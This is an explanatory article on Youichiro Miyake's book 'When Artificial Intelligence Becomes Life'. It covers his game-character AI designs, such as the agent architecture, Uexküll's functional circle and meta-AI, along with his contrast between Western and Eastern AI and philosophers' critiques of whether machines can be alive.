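# Youichiro Miyake's 『人工知能が「生命」になるとき』 ("When Artificial Intelligence Becomes 'Life'")

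## The book, its author and its reception

*人工知能が「生命」になるとき* ("When Artificial Intelligence Becomes 'Life'") is a Japanese book by Youichiro Miyake, who develops artificial intelligence for video games and holds a post at the University of Tokyo. PLANETS published it around 2020. In the book, Miyake asks when an artificial intelligence could become lifelike and autonomous. The corner brackets around 生命 ("life") work much like English quotation marks and leave some doubt about how literally to take the word.

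PLANETS is a magazine of criticism and a book imprint. Its editor-in-chief is the critic Tsunehiro Uno, according to the publisher Home-sha's author page, *宇野常寛*. The imprint had already published a book that described computers in terms of nature, Ochiai's *デジタルネイチャー 生態系を為す汎神化した計算機による侘と寂* (2018), whose subtitle refers to computers that form an ecosystem.

A table in Miyake's later lecture slides, *人工知能の足場として哲学はいかに機能するか* ("How Does Philosophy Serve as a Foothold for Artificial Intelligence?"; Miyake, 2022), may follow the plan of the PLANETS book. Its labels include a chapter 0 and a chapter 10, and its headings cover the direction of inquiry, ways of building an AI, what the AI stands on, how it engages with the world, mutual understanding, how it lives with people, AI as an environment, language, the future, and forms of existence. The PLANETS book is a plausible match because Miyake's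 earlier philosophical series are divided into "nights" instead of chapters. But the slide does not name the book, so the table is only a clue to the book's contents.

### Miyake's work in games and philosophy

Miyake, born in 1975, studied mathematics at Kyoto University and physics at Osaka University, then entered a doctoral programme in engineering at the University of Tokyo, according to the author note in Miyake and Oyama (2020), *人工知能のための哲学塾 未来社会篇* ("Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence: Future Society"). The interviewer in Massive Mesh Ambitions' *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), part of a media project about the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, describes Miyake as both a specially appointed professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science and a developer of game AI at one of Japan's best-known game companies. Miyake still held the university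 post in May 2026, when giving a lecture on a society of AI agents, *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* (2026), to a Japanese government study group. An agent here is a program that senses its surroundings, decides and acts.

Miyake (2026), in the slides *ゲームと人工知能* ("Games and Artificial Intelligence"), divides game AI into two kinds. One plays a game from the outside, as in shogi, chess and go, and includes the champion-beating programs that most people think of first. The other is part of the game itself, as in Mario, Zelda and Fortnite. Universities study the first kind, while companies develop the second, because academics can rarely make a game of their own.

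Miyake works mainly in industry. For the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Miyake wrote the overview to a group of articles on the AI in particular commercial games, including titles from Koei, Capcom and Bandai Namco. This background is relevant to how Miyake approaches the concept of life. While a go program only has to win, a game character has to convince a player that somebody is there, and a developer can work on that for years without needing to decide whether the character is alive.

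The philosophical side of Miyake's work appears in the three-part "Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence" series, which BNN published as books. Miyake sets out the topics of each part in the 2022 slides.

| Part | Topics of the five main nights |
|---|---|
| Western philosophy | Husserl's phenomenology; Uexküll and the Umwelt; Descartes and mechanism; Derrida, difference and sensation; Merleau-Ponty and perception |
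| Eastern philosophy | Zhuangzi; Toshihiko Izutsu and the inner life of an AI; Buddhism; Nagarjuna and Indian philosophy; Zen |
| Future society | Whether people and AI can understand each other; what society AI will build; whether AI will form a culture; whether people and AI can love each other; what happiness is for an AI |

Phenomenology, the starting point of the Western part, is the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as one kind of creature perceives it and can act on it. Miyake's stated aim is practical. Builders can use human inner life as a guide to giving an AI an inner life, and human society as a guide to getting AIs to form one. Philosophy provides descriptions that an engineer might design from.

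A recurring theme in the Western part is embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in a world. On another slide, Miyake traces this view through Husserl, Uexküll, Henri Bergson, the movement scientist Nikolai Bernstein, the psychologist James Gibson and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and calls it a thin thread that few people have told as one story. Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, also draws on phenomenology and the philosophy of biology to examine what intelligence means in AI.

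*Future Society*, the third volume, is 451 pages long and appeared in July 2020, close to when the PLANETS book came out. Miyake wrote it with Takumi Oyama. BNN describes it as turning to the relation between AI and society, after two volumes that explored the nature of intelligence and of human beings through Western and then Eastern philosophy.

Miyake was thinking about life before then. His January 2019 lecture *デジハリ講義 第7回「人工知能と哲学」* ("Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy") (Miyake, 2019) included chapters on the origin of life and intelligence, the environment and the character, and the choice between reflex and autonomy. These subjects are closely related to the question in the book's title, but a lecture outline can't show how Miyake answered it about a year later.

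Miyake has since published a book on the AI of strategy games (October 2021). *人工知能のうしろから世界をのぞいてみる* (2024) ("Peering at the World from Behind Artificial Intelligence") collects essays from journals of thought and criticism and from the AI society's own journal. Miyake's *AIはニュータイプの夢を見るか* (2026) deals with AI and science fiction. Miyake also co-edited a 2024 volume of dialogues between AI researchers and humanities scholars, which appears in *人工知能と哲学、惑星的思考、人間中心ではないデザイン* (2025), a reading list by the research studio De-Silo. The editors organised the dialogues around four questions about what communication, consciousness, society and the real world are for an AI. Life is not one of the four topics, though it is hard to discuss any of them at length without raising it.

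### Three meanings of "becoming life"

The title does not distinguish between three questions that need different evidence: whether an AI seems alive to people, whether it acts autonomously, and whether it is alive.

Whether an AI seems alive depends on the people who meet it. A designer can test this by watching players or asking them, and can make the AI seem more alive through its timing, movement and speech. Miyake connects this to popular culture. Academic researchers build AI one function at a time, while science fiction, anime and games start from the AI that people would like to have, such as the robot boy Astro Boy, and work back to the techniques it would need. Miyake sees only a narrow connection between the two approaches and argues that widening it would help each develop the other. This is a sensible programme for making better characters, but it provides no test of whether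 a character is alive or only seems so.

Appearances can also mislead people about where an AI is, or how many AIs there are. Miyake raised this in a 2023 note on Osawa, Kawazoe and colleagues (2022), *Watashi-tachi wa AI o Shinrai dekiruka?* ("Can We Trust AI?"), a volume of interviews to which he contributed. A person may believe they are dealing with an AI on their own phone or computer when they are communicating with a company's server. Miyake was concerned with what exactly that person is trusting. The example also complicates any claim that an AI is alive, because the friendly individual on the screen may not correspond to any separate thing.

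In engineering, autonomy means acting without step-by-step instruction. Even a cleaning robot is autonomous in this sense, though few people would call it alive. Miyake uses cleaning robots as an example of a narrow machine that works around the clock but can only clean.

Philosophers and biologists often use "autonomous" in a stronger sense, for a system that has aims of its own. In a survey of AI's history, Harvey (2024) observes that most AI research has tried to make tools for people to use, and that such tools "have no agency or motivations of their own". Harvey regrets that researchers have noticed the split between computational and cybernetic methods of building AI but not the matching split in how they frame the problem. A system's methods can therefore draw heavily on biology while the system still has no purposes except those its users give it.

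Miyake describes autonomy as a scale, which does not fit neatly into either sense. At one end, a creature is wholly embedded in its environment. Further along, it can act with some freedom, which Miyake calls play, and at the far end it is free of the environment. Miyake describes two wishes that pull a creature along this scale, one to melt into the world and the other to stand apart from it as something lasting. This is more demanding than the engineering definition, since a cleaning robot has no such wishes. But it describes what an autonomous intelligence would be like from the inside, and gives engineers no measurement that would show when a machine had become autonomous in this sense.

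Two terms from biology help with the separate question of what it means to be alive. Self-organisation is order that arises from many local interactions without a central plan. It is common in living things, but a snowflake has it too, so it cannot be enough for life. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the narrower term autopoiesis for a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary, as a cell does. Nakashima (2016), in *本当のAI* ("Real AI"), explains it as self-production and groups it with Uexküll's Umwelt among views of intelligence that emphasise interaction with an environment.

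By that standard current AI falls well short. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini contrasts living organisms, which draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, with today's autonomous systems, which pursue only what someone outside has assigned to them. Hossaini also thinks that strong agency of the biological kind could emerge in digital systems without high intelligence. If that is right, intelligence and life can each exist without the other. The philosopher Margaret Boden's description of general AI, which Morioka quotes, also suggests that the two are separable. Boden lists reasoning, perception, language, creativity and emotion, and of these only emotion seems as if it might require a living body.

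One of Miyake's slides links thinking to living by comparing it to metabolism. It shows a creature exchanging both matter and information with the world. Physiological metabolism handles the matter, and Miyake calls the processing of information "information metabolism", or thought. The comparison may help a designer who wants a character to be in constant exchange with its surroundings. But metabolism in a cell rebuilds the cell, whereas a program can take in data and give out actions without renewing any part of the machine it runs on. Maturana and Varela would probably also have objected to the diagram's arrows going in and out of the creature. Nakashima cites their view that the nervous system has neither input nor output, by which they meant that the outside world can disturb it but cannot instruct it.

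Some researchers would object to separating autonomy from life in this way. *Alife's Co-adventures with Human*, a session at the ALIFE 2025 conference in Kyoto, described artificial systems that cannot act without human orders as "lifeless entities that lack autonomy". Toru Nishigaki, who wrote *AI Genron* (2018), also uses autonomy to distinguish living things from machines. On this view, a system that truly set its own aims would already have what matters about life.

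The objection is persuasive if autonomy means having aims that come from the system's own needs, but not if it means working without supervision. It is hard to say what a system with nothing to maintain would need. Because the objection depends on the definition, readers of Miyake have to check which one he is using each time.

The field of artificial life has long had the same ambiguity. Artificial life is the study and building of systems that show the behaviour of living things, such as growth, adaptation and evolution, in software, machines or chemistry. This definition covers only behaviour, but some researchers in the field claim more. In *人工生命化する社会の共通原理を目指して* ("Towards a Principle of an Alifying Society"), Ikegami (2016) begins by observing that advanced technology often behaves like a living organism, then calls for a new discipline based on the idea that life arises in massive flows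 of data. The observation is easy to accept, but the idea about data flows is a claim about what life is, which lifelike behaviour alone cannot establish.

### Reception

There is little evidence of how critics and readers received the PLANETS book, and Miyake's standing in game AI is not evidence of its reception. The reception of related work is better documented. When Massive Mesh Ambitions introduced Miyake to an international audience in 2023, the interviewer traced "Western AI" and "Eastern AI", Miyake's terms for two traditions of building AI, to the BNN series and did not mention the PLANETS book.

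The PLANETS book's absence from De-Silo's reading list is more significant, because the list's theme was so close to the book's. The studio drew up the list of 22 titles for a Tokyo symposium in October 2025 on the artificialisation of life, intelligence and the planet. It includes the volume of dialogues that Miyake co-edited and a book that collects feature articles from the *Ghost in the Shell* project, for which Miyake gave the 2023 interview. However, two people chose the list for a single event, and any list of 22 leaves out many good books.

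People who don't read Japanese can learn about Miyake's ideas from the 2023 interview, which Massive Mesh Ambitions also published in English, and from his short English note on *Can We Trust AI?* on the University of Tokyo's website.

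## A game character with a body and a world of its own

A non-player character is any figure in a game that the player does not control, such as a monster, a soldier or a companion. Miyake draws a good deal on biology to make one behave as if it were alive. In *次世代デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の研究課題について* (2012), he wrote that game AI had become a field of its own within ten years, borrowing concepts from cognitive science, psychology and biology. He sets out the engineering in his doctoral thesis, *デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の動的連携モデルとその実装* ("A Dynamic Cooperation Model of Artificial Intelligence in Digital Games and Its Implementation"), and more of the biology in the 2019 lecture on AI and philosophy.

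### The agent architecture

Miyake describes three stages in how game characters are controlled. At first, a developer steers the character like a puppet, telling it to go to a certain coordinate and speak a certain line. Later, the character follows a fixed pattern, such as repeatedly charging at the player. Finally, it becomes an autonomous agent.

The design behind this last stage, the agent architecture, came from robotics. A group at the MIT Media Lab adapted it for virtual creatures in the late 1990s and presented the result to game developers in 2001, and the shooting game *Halo* used it the same year. It has six modules:

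1. **Sensors** take in information from the character's surroundings.
2. **Recognition** combines that information into a single picture of the world.
3. **Memory** stores the picture, so that other modules can use it.
4. **Decision** selects what to do.
5. **Action generation** turns the decision into one coherent movement.
6. **Effectors** carry the movement out. In a game these include weapons and magic as well as limbs.

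The character's action changes the world, its sensors pick up the change, and the process starts again. Miyake regards this loop through the world as the basic principle that makes a character autonomous. A second flow of information stays inside the character, and Miyake associates it with recollection and inner thought.

The character makes decisions in several layers at once. In one of Miyake's examples, when an enemy brings down a sword, the lowest layer makes the character dodge. If the sword is slow, the next layer suppresses the dodge and has the character block with a shield and strike back. A higher layer can make the character abandon the fight and run, and the top layer handles decisions about the whole stage, including whether to help a companion. Each layer has its own sensors, so the character can react before the higher layers have settled on a strategy. Miyake adapted this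 arrangement from the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1985.

A character gets its body from a "body layer" between its decisions and its animation. This layer keeps track of what the character is doing and which actions are possible, so that a character on a ladder does not try to swing a sword. Developers also run each body's animations on a test stage and record how far it can punch or how high it can jump. A character that sees a beetle on a tree can then check whether it can jump high enough to reach the beetle. If this is difficult to work out, Miyake is happy for the character just to try, since it does not have to be perfect.

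The body layer is in tension with embodiment because it is meant to let the decision-making part ignore differences between bodies. A large game may have hundreds of characters, and developers don't want to write a separate AI for each. According to the thesis, this approach works tolerably for two-legged characters but poorly for a mix of four-legged, eight-legged and floating monsters, which may each need their own AI. These monsters are better evidence for embodiment than the standard design is.

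### Uexküll's functional circle

Uexküll called the loop that connects an animal with an object in its surroundings a "functional circle". Miyake's lecture goes straight from Uexküll's diagram to the agent architecture. The parts of the two match closely, but the exact pairing in this table is an interpretation.

| Part of the functional circle | What happens there | Nearest part of the agent architecture |
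|---|---|---|
| Object | Gives off stimuli and undergoes the animal's actions | An object or character in the game world |
| Receptor | Turns a stimulus into a nervous excitation, which serves as a sign | Sensors |
| Perceptual network | Tells things apart by their combinations of signs | Recognition |
| Action network | Excites the nerves for a particular pattern of movement | Action generation |
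| Effector | Moves the muscles | Effectors |

Uexküll thought that in higher animals, stimuli no longer pass directly to the nerves that control movement. The central nervous system builds an inner world between stimulus and movement, which he called the counter-world. An animal that runs from a predator is therefore running from its image of the predator in the counter-world. Memory and decision-making occupy the same position in Miyake's design, because a character acts on its stored picture of the game, which can be wrong.

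Characters can also have different pictures of the same world. Developers divide the ground into patches and give each patch a number for how hard it is to cross, and the character looks for a route with a low total. They raise the numbers near a lake for a monster that dislikes water, and lower them on snow for one that moves well there. Two monsters can then take different routes across the same map, each avoiding what is difficult for it, which is a simple working version of an Umwelt.

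Miyake also equates the functional circle, a term from biology, with affordance, Gibson's term in psychology for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. Game developers write affordances into objects as data. The data for a sofa in *BioShock Infinite* specifies that characters can sit on it, and where. Developers also attach a point to a high window for characters to look up at, so a character who comes near appears to gaze outside, which can look like curiosity.

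The comparison with Uexküll is weakest here because a game developer writes both the character's needs and its environment. In a passage Miyake quotes, Uexküll insists that nature does not force the animal to adapt, and that the animal shapes its environment to its own needs. A game character has a point of view in the sense that its data differ from another character's, but it did nothing to create that point of view.

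### Three cycles of a hungry animal

The following example, with invented numbers, uses utility-based decision-making, one of seven methods Miyake lists. In this method, the program scores each possible action and chooses the one with the highest score.

An animal stands at 0 metres on a straight path. There is a berry bush at 8 metres, and the player is standing still at 14 metres. The animal can sense anything within 10 metres and can move 8 metres per cycle. Its hunger starts at 35 and rises by 10 each cycle. It has two actions:

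- **Feed:** walk to the bush, or eat if already there. The score equals the hunger value.
- **Flee:** run 8 metres back. The score is 20 × (10 − distance to the player) if the animal can sense the player, and 0 otherwise.

| Cycle | Animal's position | Distance to player | Feed score | Flee score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 14 m (not sensed) | 35 | 0 | Walks to the bush |
| 2 | 8 m | 6 m | 45 | 80 | Runs back |
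| 3 | 0 m | 14 m (not sensed) | 55 | 0 | Walks to the bush again |

In the first cycle, the animal senses only the bush. Its movement then brings the player into range, which changes the scores and sends the animal back to where it started. There it can no longer sense the player, so it sets off again. If nothing else changes, it keeps going back and forth until the sixth cycle, when its hunger reaches 85 and it eats with the player watching.

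An observer would probably say the animal was nervous and then became desperate, though the program has no rule for hesitation. The behaviour comes from two scores and the loop through the world. It is also sensitive to the designer's choices. If the 20 in the second rule were a 5, the flee score at the bush would be only 20, and the animal would eat in the second cycle and seem tame. Adding a memory of the player would make the animal seem more intelligent, because it could wait at a distance instead of forgetting the danger as soon as the player was out of range.

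### Character AI, spatial AI and meta-AI

So far the character has acted alone. In a full game, Miyake divides the work among three systems:

- **Character AI** is the mind of an individual character, and runs the loop described above.
- **Spatial AI** analyses the terrain. It finds paths and good positions, and supplies the results to the other two.
- **Meta-AI** watches the whole game and directs its characters and events. It can place characters, give them orders and adjust the difficulty or the pace.

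Meta-AI has an agent architecture too, but its sensors and effectors cover the entire game world. Miyake still uses this division in the 2026 lecture, where he also applies it to cities.

The three systems can conflict. If the meta-AI controlled every movement, the characters would be puppets again, and if it had no control, nothing would shape the player's experience. In Miyake's solution, the meta-AI sets a character's "AI mode", and the character uses its own abilities to work out how to act in that mode. Miyake requires characters to keep their autonomy while carrying out an order.

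*Final Fantasy XV* (2016), a large role-playing game from Square Enix, used this design from an early stage. *Game AI techniques from algorithmic approach to machine learning* (Miyake and Manabe, 2018) lists Miyake as the game's AI lead. The developers defined nine AI modes and implemented them in 5,978 places, and the spatial AI handled 135 kinds of query about positions. Monsters and soldiers had decision structures three levels deep, while the player's companions had fifteen levels. Miyake explains that a monster fights for seconds or minutes and then leaves, whereas a companion stays with the player for dozens of hours. The player has that long to notice repetition, so a companion needs a far more complex decision structure to keep seeming like a living person.

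These figures measure how much the systems were connected, not how alive the characters seemed. Miyake also ran an experiment with 26 people who had experience making games. They read descriptions of this model and of a similar one with a simpler navigation system instead of spatial AI, and suggested new ideas for *Pac-Man* after each. The participants suggested more ideas involving the AI systems and their cooperation after reading about Miyake's model. This is useful evidence about designers, but the experiment did not collect players' opinions.

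Developers have an economic reason to make characters autonomous, even if they have no interest in creating life. Miyake estimates that controlling every character in a large game by hand would take the equivalent of 6.09 million scripts, about 180 times the 33,000 needed to build the AI systems. A small game would need only 2,260 hand-written scripts, so the AI is not worth building. Miyake assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, but the difference for a large game is big enough to allow for substantial error.

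The resulting character has autonomy over how it pursues its goals. A soldier in *Final Fantasy XV* can choose its path and when to attack, but another system decides when a soldier should appear and what mode it is in. This meets the engineering definition of autonomy but not the stronger one.

### Artificial life and self-organisation in games

Some lifelike behaviour needs no director, as in two examples of artificial evolution that Miyake's 2019 lecture takes from the programming author Mat Buckland. Both use a genetic algorithm, which tries out many versions of a controller, keeps the best and produces altered copies for the next generation. In one, a simulated racer at first travels only a short way round a track, but gets much further after a hundred or more generations. In the other, a spacecraft has to land upright on a platform under gravity. Its early attempts fail badly, but by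 the 35th generation it comes close to succeeding.

In both cases the steering evolved without a programmer writing it, but someone chose to score the racer on distance and the spacecraft on landing upright. In nature no one sets the score, and organisms that fail to survive and reproduce leave no descendants.

Self-organisation is easiest to see in a flock. Craig Reynolds's "boids" of 1987 serve here as an illustration from outside Miyake's own work. Each simulated bird follows three rules:

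- **Separation:** move away from a neighbour that is too close.
- **Alignment:** match the direction and speed of nearby birds.
- **Cohesion:** move towards the centre of the nearby group.

A flock forms and turns together without a leader or any rule about flocks. In *人工生命の手法を用いたシューティングゲームの作成* ("Making a Shooting Game with Artificial-Life Methods"), Kondo and Matsuda applied the rules that produce this behavior to the player's craft and the enemy craft in a shooting game. They wanted the craft to look as though a person were operating them.

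In *Pac-Man* (1980), by contrast, the ghosts attack in waves that the game coordinates for them. Miyake treats the timing of the waves as an early form of meta-AI, along with the control of speed and of how many enemies appear. A player might suppose that the ghosts organise the waves among themselves, since it can be hard to tell a designed pattern from an emergent one from the screen alone. A player's impression of life is therefore poor evidence of how the behaviour arose.

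Most characters mix the two. In the hungry animal example, a designer set the hunger rate, the sensing radius and both scoring rules, while the nervous pacing emerged from their interaction. Better rules would produce richer behaviour, but a designer would still have chosen the numbers.

### What the character still lacks

Miyake describes a game character's body as a surface model, a skeleton and a set of animations. This body needs no upkeep. In one example, nothing happens when an animal's hunger value passes 100 unless a designer adds a rule that the animal dies. Even with that rule, eating would lower the hunger value without repairing anything.

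Miyake is aware that the body is underdeveloped. In the thesis, he observes that researchers have studied animation and decision-making separately and have no basic theory of how to connect them. In the 2019 lecture, he proposes to begin looking for characters with "body and nerves" and offers two ideas for achieving this.

The first comes from neuroscience. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to another part of the brain, which compares the copy with what the senses report. If they match, the person feels that they made the movement. A person whose arm is bumped still feels that the arm is theirs, but not that they moved it. Miyake adds such a copy to the agent architecture, where it would help the character build an image of its own body.

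The second idea comes from Bernstein, who divided movement into levels, from posture and rhythm up to whole actions such as shaving. The lower levels run mostly on their own and support the higher ones. In Miyake's version, a leading level would hold the intention and outline of a movement, and a background level would fit the animation to the surroundings. A character built this way should move more convincingly and might know its own body better, but neither idea gives it a body it has to keep alive.

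Needs are even harder to create. Miyake observes in the same lecture that Buddhism tries to free people from their attachments, while an AI developer has the opposite problem of giving a machine any. He pairs this with homeostasis, the way a living thing keeps its internal condition steady, and treats every action as disturbing it. Animals don't choose their needs any more than a game character does, since evolution supplied them. But an animal's hunger reflects a real shortage that will eventually kill it, while the hunger value in the example is only a count of cycles. A designer could connect that value to something the program really depends on, such as memory or electrical power. The character would then have something to lose, though a person would still have chosen what counts as a loss.

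## Western AI, Eastern AI and what it takes to be alive

Miyake contrasts Western AI with Eastern AI to question the order in which game developers usually build a character. They first break its intelligence down into functions such as sensing, memory and decision, then add a body and needs. As Massive Mesh Ambitions summarises the contrast, Western AI starts from words and logic, works from the top down and defines an intelligence by what it can do. Eastern AI starts from the body and its relations, works from the bottom up and puts existence before function.

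Miyake bases his argument on how the two traditions view language. Western philosophy, influenced by monotheism, tends to treat words and concepts as close to God, while Eastern philosophy treats them as illusory and passing. People who trust words will expect a machine to be intelligent if it runs a good enough description of intelligence, but those who distrust words will expect the description to miss whatever was there before anyone described it. Miyake thinks this difference affects both how people develop AI and how readily they accept it.

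The interviewer also wrote in December 2023 that Western AI was expected to reach an impasse. That prediction looks wrong so far, since models trained mainly on language have improved quickly since then. These models also only partly fit the label "Western AI", because they are made from words, as Western AI should be, but learn from examples rather than from rules someone wrote from the top down.

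In the 2022 slides, Miyake presents the contrast as two dreams, in the table that may follow the plan of the PLANETS book. These are some of its rows.

| | The West's dream | The East's dream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of inquiry | Horizontal, combining parts | Vertical, into the chaos of existence |
| Way of building | Taking a mechanism apart | Letting intelligence come into being |
| What the AI stands on | A specific problem | A body |
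| Relation to the world | Reconstructs it as information | Melts into it through the body |
| Mutual understanding | Of functions | Of existence |
| Language | Builds with words | Strips words away |

Miyake calls the Western method "Cartesian construction", in which a builder stacks up components to make an intelligence. He calls the Eastern method "Bergsonian subtraction", in which the builder extracts an intelligence from chaos. Bergson thought perception leaves out most of the world and keeps what matters for action. A builder following this idea would focus less on adding abilities and more on deciding what the creature should ignore.

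### What the Eastern ideas would change in a design

Miyake takes several ideas from Buddhism and related traditions, mostly through the philosopher Toshihiko Izutsu and the Buddhist scholar Koitsu Yokoyama. Some of the design consequences below are Miyake's own, and others illustrate what the ideas would imply.

Miyake's slides *Mindfulness and AI* (2019) show the human mind in layers, with language giving it structure and dividing the world into separate things. In the deepest layer, a person takes self and world to be one. In Miyake's account, Eastern philosophy trains people to return to an undivided state, which different traditions call chaos or the Dao, and then follows how a person arises from it.

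A game developer normally starts with a list of labelled objects, such as a bush, a ladder and a player. To apply the Eastern idea, the developer would instead hide the labels and let the character work out what counts as a thing from what its body can do with it. This would take a lot of resources, and it would be odd in a game, where the labels already exist and are correct.

**Perception grows out of stored experience.** The Buddhist consciousness-only school distinguishes eight kinds of consciousness. Five belong to the senses, one to thinking, and one clings to the idea of a self. The eighth, the store consciousness, lies beneath the others. It holds the seeds from which they grow, and it produces and maintains the body. Miyake asks whether an engineer could implement the process by which cognition arises from this store.

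In a design based on the store consciousness, past experience would shape what the character perceives, rather than only being stored in a memory module. A character once bitten by a dog would see the next dog as a threat before making any decision about it. The clinging layer would supply the attachments that Miyake wants to give machines.

Dependent arising is the Buddhist teaching that each thing exists only through its conditions. Miyake describes it as a structure with no centre, in which no one thing is simply the cause and another the effect. A developer could apply this by removing the module that makes the final decision, so that behaviour comes from many parts influencing one another, as it does in a flock. A companion's courage would then depend on who was standing nearby and what had just happened to them, rather than on a stored number.

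Huayan, a school of Chinese Buddhism, extends the idea of dependent arising and holds that all things interpenetrate. Miyake quotes a passage by Izutsu explaining that nothing can ever arise alone, because all things arise together at every moment. Miyake observes that the agent architecture, by contrast, treats the world and the intelligence as separate. In the alternative he sketches, the self comes into being along with the world more than it thinks about the world.

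Taken literally, this is more than a computer can handle. A scene with 1,000 objects has 499,500 pairs, before counting any relation among three or more objects. An engineer would have to choose which relations to leave out, and that would divide up the world again. Huayan is more useful as a warning that engineers choose how to divide up the world, and that a character may behave woodenly because someone left out a relation.

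### A question-answering system and a companion

The practical difference depends on the product. For example, one person might ask a question-answering system how to treat frostbite, while someone playing a game might tell a companion in a mountain hut, "I'm cold."

| | Built on the Western view | Built on the Eastern view |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering system | Relates the question to medical knowledge and returns an answer | Has a body that cold can harm, and answers partly from what cold has done to it |
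| Companion character | Recognises a complaint and chooses a suitable action, such as lighting a fire | Has been losing heat too and is already near the fire; the remark makes it move over |

The Eastern approach does little to improve the question-answering system. The right treatment for frostbite is the same whoever recommends it, and a user asking about it would rather the system had medical knowledge than memories of winter.

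It is more useful for the companion, which has a reason to act when nobody is speaking. A single value for body heat could lead it to huddle, refuse to swim and wake early, without a separate script for each behavior. Miyake suggests that people and AIs could be linked by the shared realities of information, the unconscious, the body and the environment. A question-answering system shares mainly information with its user, while a companion can also share a place and a situation.

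However, a developer working in the Western way could write a rule that sends the companion to the fire, and the player might never notice the difference. The Eastern companion's body heat is also a number that a designer chose to include. Starting from the body is a good way to get varied, coherent behaviour, but it does not by itself give the companion the kind of existence Miyake has in mind.

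### Is there an Eastern AI?

In Kodansha's *The East* (2023), before the interview with Miyake, the critic Naoya Fujita presented the East as "fresh territory" without preconceptions from Western philosophy and religion. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú had already looked for a distinctively Eastern approach to AI and robotics in *The Eastern Construction of the Artificial Mind* (2011). He concluded that there was no real Eastern model of the artificial mind, although Eastern ideas had deeply influenced research around the world.

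Vallverdú divides research on the mind into three approaches and finds similar philosophies for each in both East and West. He matches AI based on symbols and rules with the Vienna Circle and the Mohists of ancient China, neural networks with Western philosophy of mind and Buddhism, and embodied AI with phenomenology and Buddhism. India also had philosophers who separated mind from body. These matches are loose, and similar ideas don't prove influence, but they do refute any simple division between a logical West and an embodied East.

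Miyake's own sources also blur the division between East and West. The "Eastern" method of subtraction is named after a French philosopher, and the thinkers Miyake follows on embodiment are mostly European. His Eastern material includes Ibn Arabi, a Muslim mystic who described a path up to the single source of all things and another back down into the world. Islam is strictly monotheistic, so if monotheism made Western philosophers trust words, it is hard to see why it did not do the same to Ibn Arabi.

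The scholar of religion Satoko Fujiwara objects to this style of explanation. In *AI時代の宗教と宗教学* ("Religion and Religious Studies in the Age of AI"), Fujiwara accepts that the all-powerful AI of some predictions resembles the God of monotheism, but points out that the resemblance doesn't show that one caused the other. Christians have also held that no machine could have a soul unless God put one there, which leads to the opposite prediction. Fujiwara describes a European scholar who found a Japanese android of the bodhisattva Kannon frightening and took its acceptance in Japan as proof of animism. Fujiwara suspects that people use religious tradition to explain whatever feels strange to them. The objection also applies to Nishigaki, who, according to Yamamoto, traces the dream of superhuman AI to the creator God, the divine word and the chosen people.

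A further problem with Miyake's picture of a world with a god in everything is that the East has preconceptions of its own, some of them fairly recent. One slide places a human, a deer, a paramecium, the virtual singer Hatsune Miku and a Tamagotchi side by side, under the traditional Japanese phrase "eight million gods". In 1974 the roboticist Masahiro Mori made a related claim, that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. The Buddhist scholar Shigeki Moro, in *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-Nature, Ethics"; 2020), criticises Mori for granting robots this nature without recognising any non-human being as ethical. Moro also discusses the Japanese Buddhist doctrine that plants can attain Buddhahood, and calls the common reading of it as native Japanese culture an invented tradition.

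Miyake's best reply is to keep the contrast but use "Western" and "Eastern" as names for two directions of work, open to anyone anywhere. Vallverdú's article supports this reply as well as the objection. It describes how Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch combined Buddhism with cognitive science in 1991 to argue that a mind and its world bring each other about. Brooks, in the United States, built robots from the bottom up. Buddhist ideas can evidently help researchers outside Asia think about minds, and a designer needs nothing more from them. But Miyake would lose the explanation of why Japan and the West differ, along with any suggestion that Japanese developers have a natural advantage.

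### Could "existence first" produce life?

Read this way, Eastern AI is a proposal to build existence first and let functions grow from it. Whether the result could be alive depends on what "existence" requires.

As Yamamoto explains it, Nishigaki's *AI Genron* describes a machine as an open system under outside control. Someone else sets its rules, and an observer can in principle inspect them. The book describes a living thing as a closed, autonomous system that changes its own rules as it adapts. The way it changes them also changes, and nobody outside can observe or predict how.

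Miyake's character fails this test because developers write its rules. Even a controller that evolves in a simulation changes by a procedure that a programmer wrote and can read. Miyake might agree, since he said in the 2026 lecture that fully autonomous AI does not exist yet. The weak point in Nishigaki's test is the phrase "in principle". Engineers often cannot predict what a large neural network will do. Nishigaki replies that the network's algorithm still fixes the outcome, but anyone who thinks that animals obey the laws of physics can say much the same about a dog.

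Nishigaki returned to the subject in *AI人類学* (2026) ("AI Anthropology"), a book on generative AI and what Nishigaki calls "trans-ethics". Its publisher, Kodansha, says it points to a "third way" between simply affirming AI and rejecting it. That position is compatible with believing that no machine is alive.

Morioka approaches the question of life through a practical difficulty called the frame problem. An AI cannot judge for itself what matters in a situation and what it can ignore. In an essay first published in Japanese in 2019, Morioka imagines a robot waiter. The robot has to know that moving a tray moves the glasses on it, but not that pulling the tray leaves the colour of the walls unchanged or that friction will not boil the water away. There are endless facts like these, and somebody has to decide which ones the robot should consider.

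Current language models can answer questions like these easily, so the problem looks different from how it did in 2019. But Morioka also discusses a harder version by the researchers Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who ask how something could matter to the system itself, and not only to its designer. Spilt water matters to the customer and the café owner, but it is hard to say why it should matter to the waiter robot.

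Morioka considers two answers. One comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger. A carpenter at work usually understands a hammer as part of the job, without first observing it and then assigning it a use. Dreyfus examined several attempts to build this kind of understanding into AI, including Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman based on a video game about throwing blocks of ice. Pengi represented objects by the roles they played for the agent. Dreyfus thought the program still missed the experience of being drawn to act, as someone leaving a room is drawn to the door.

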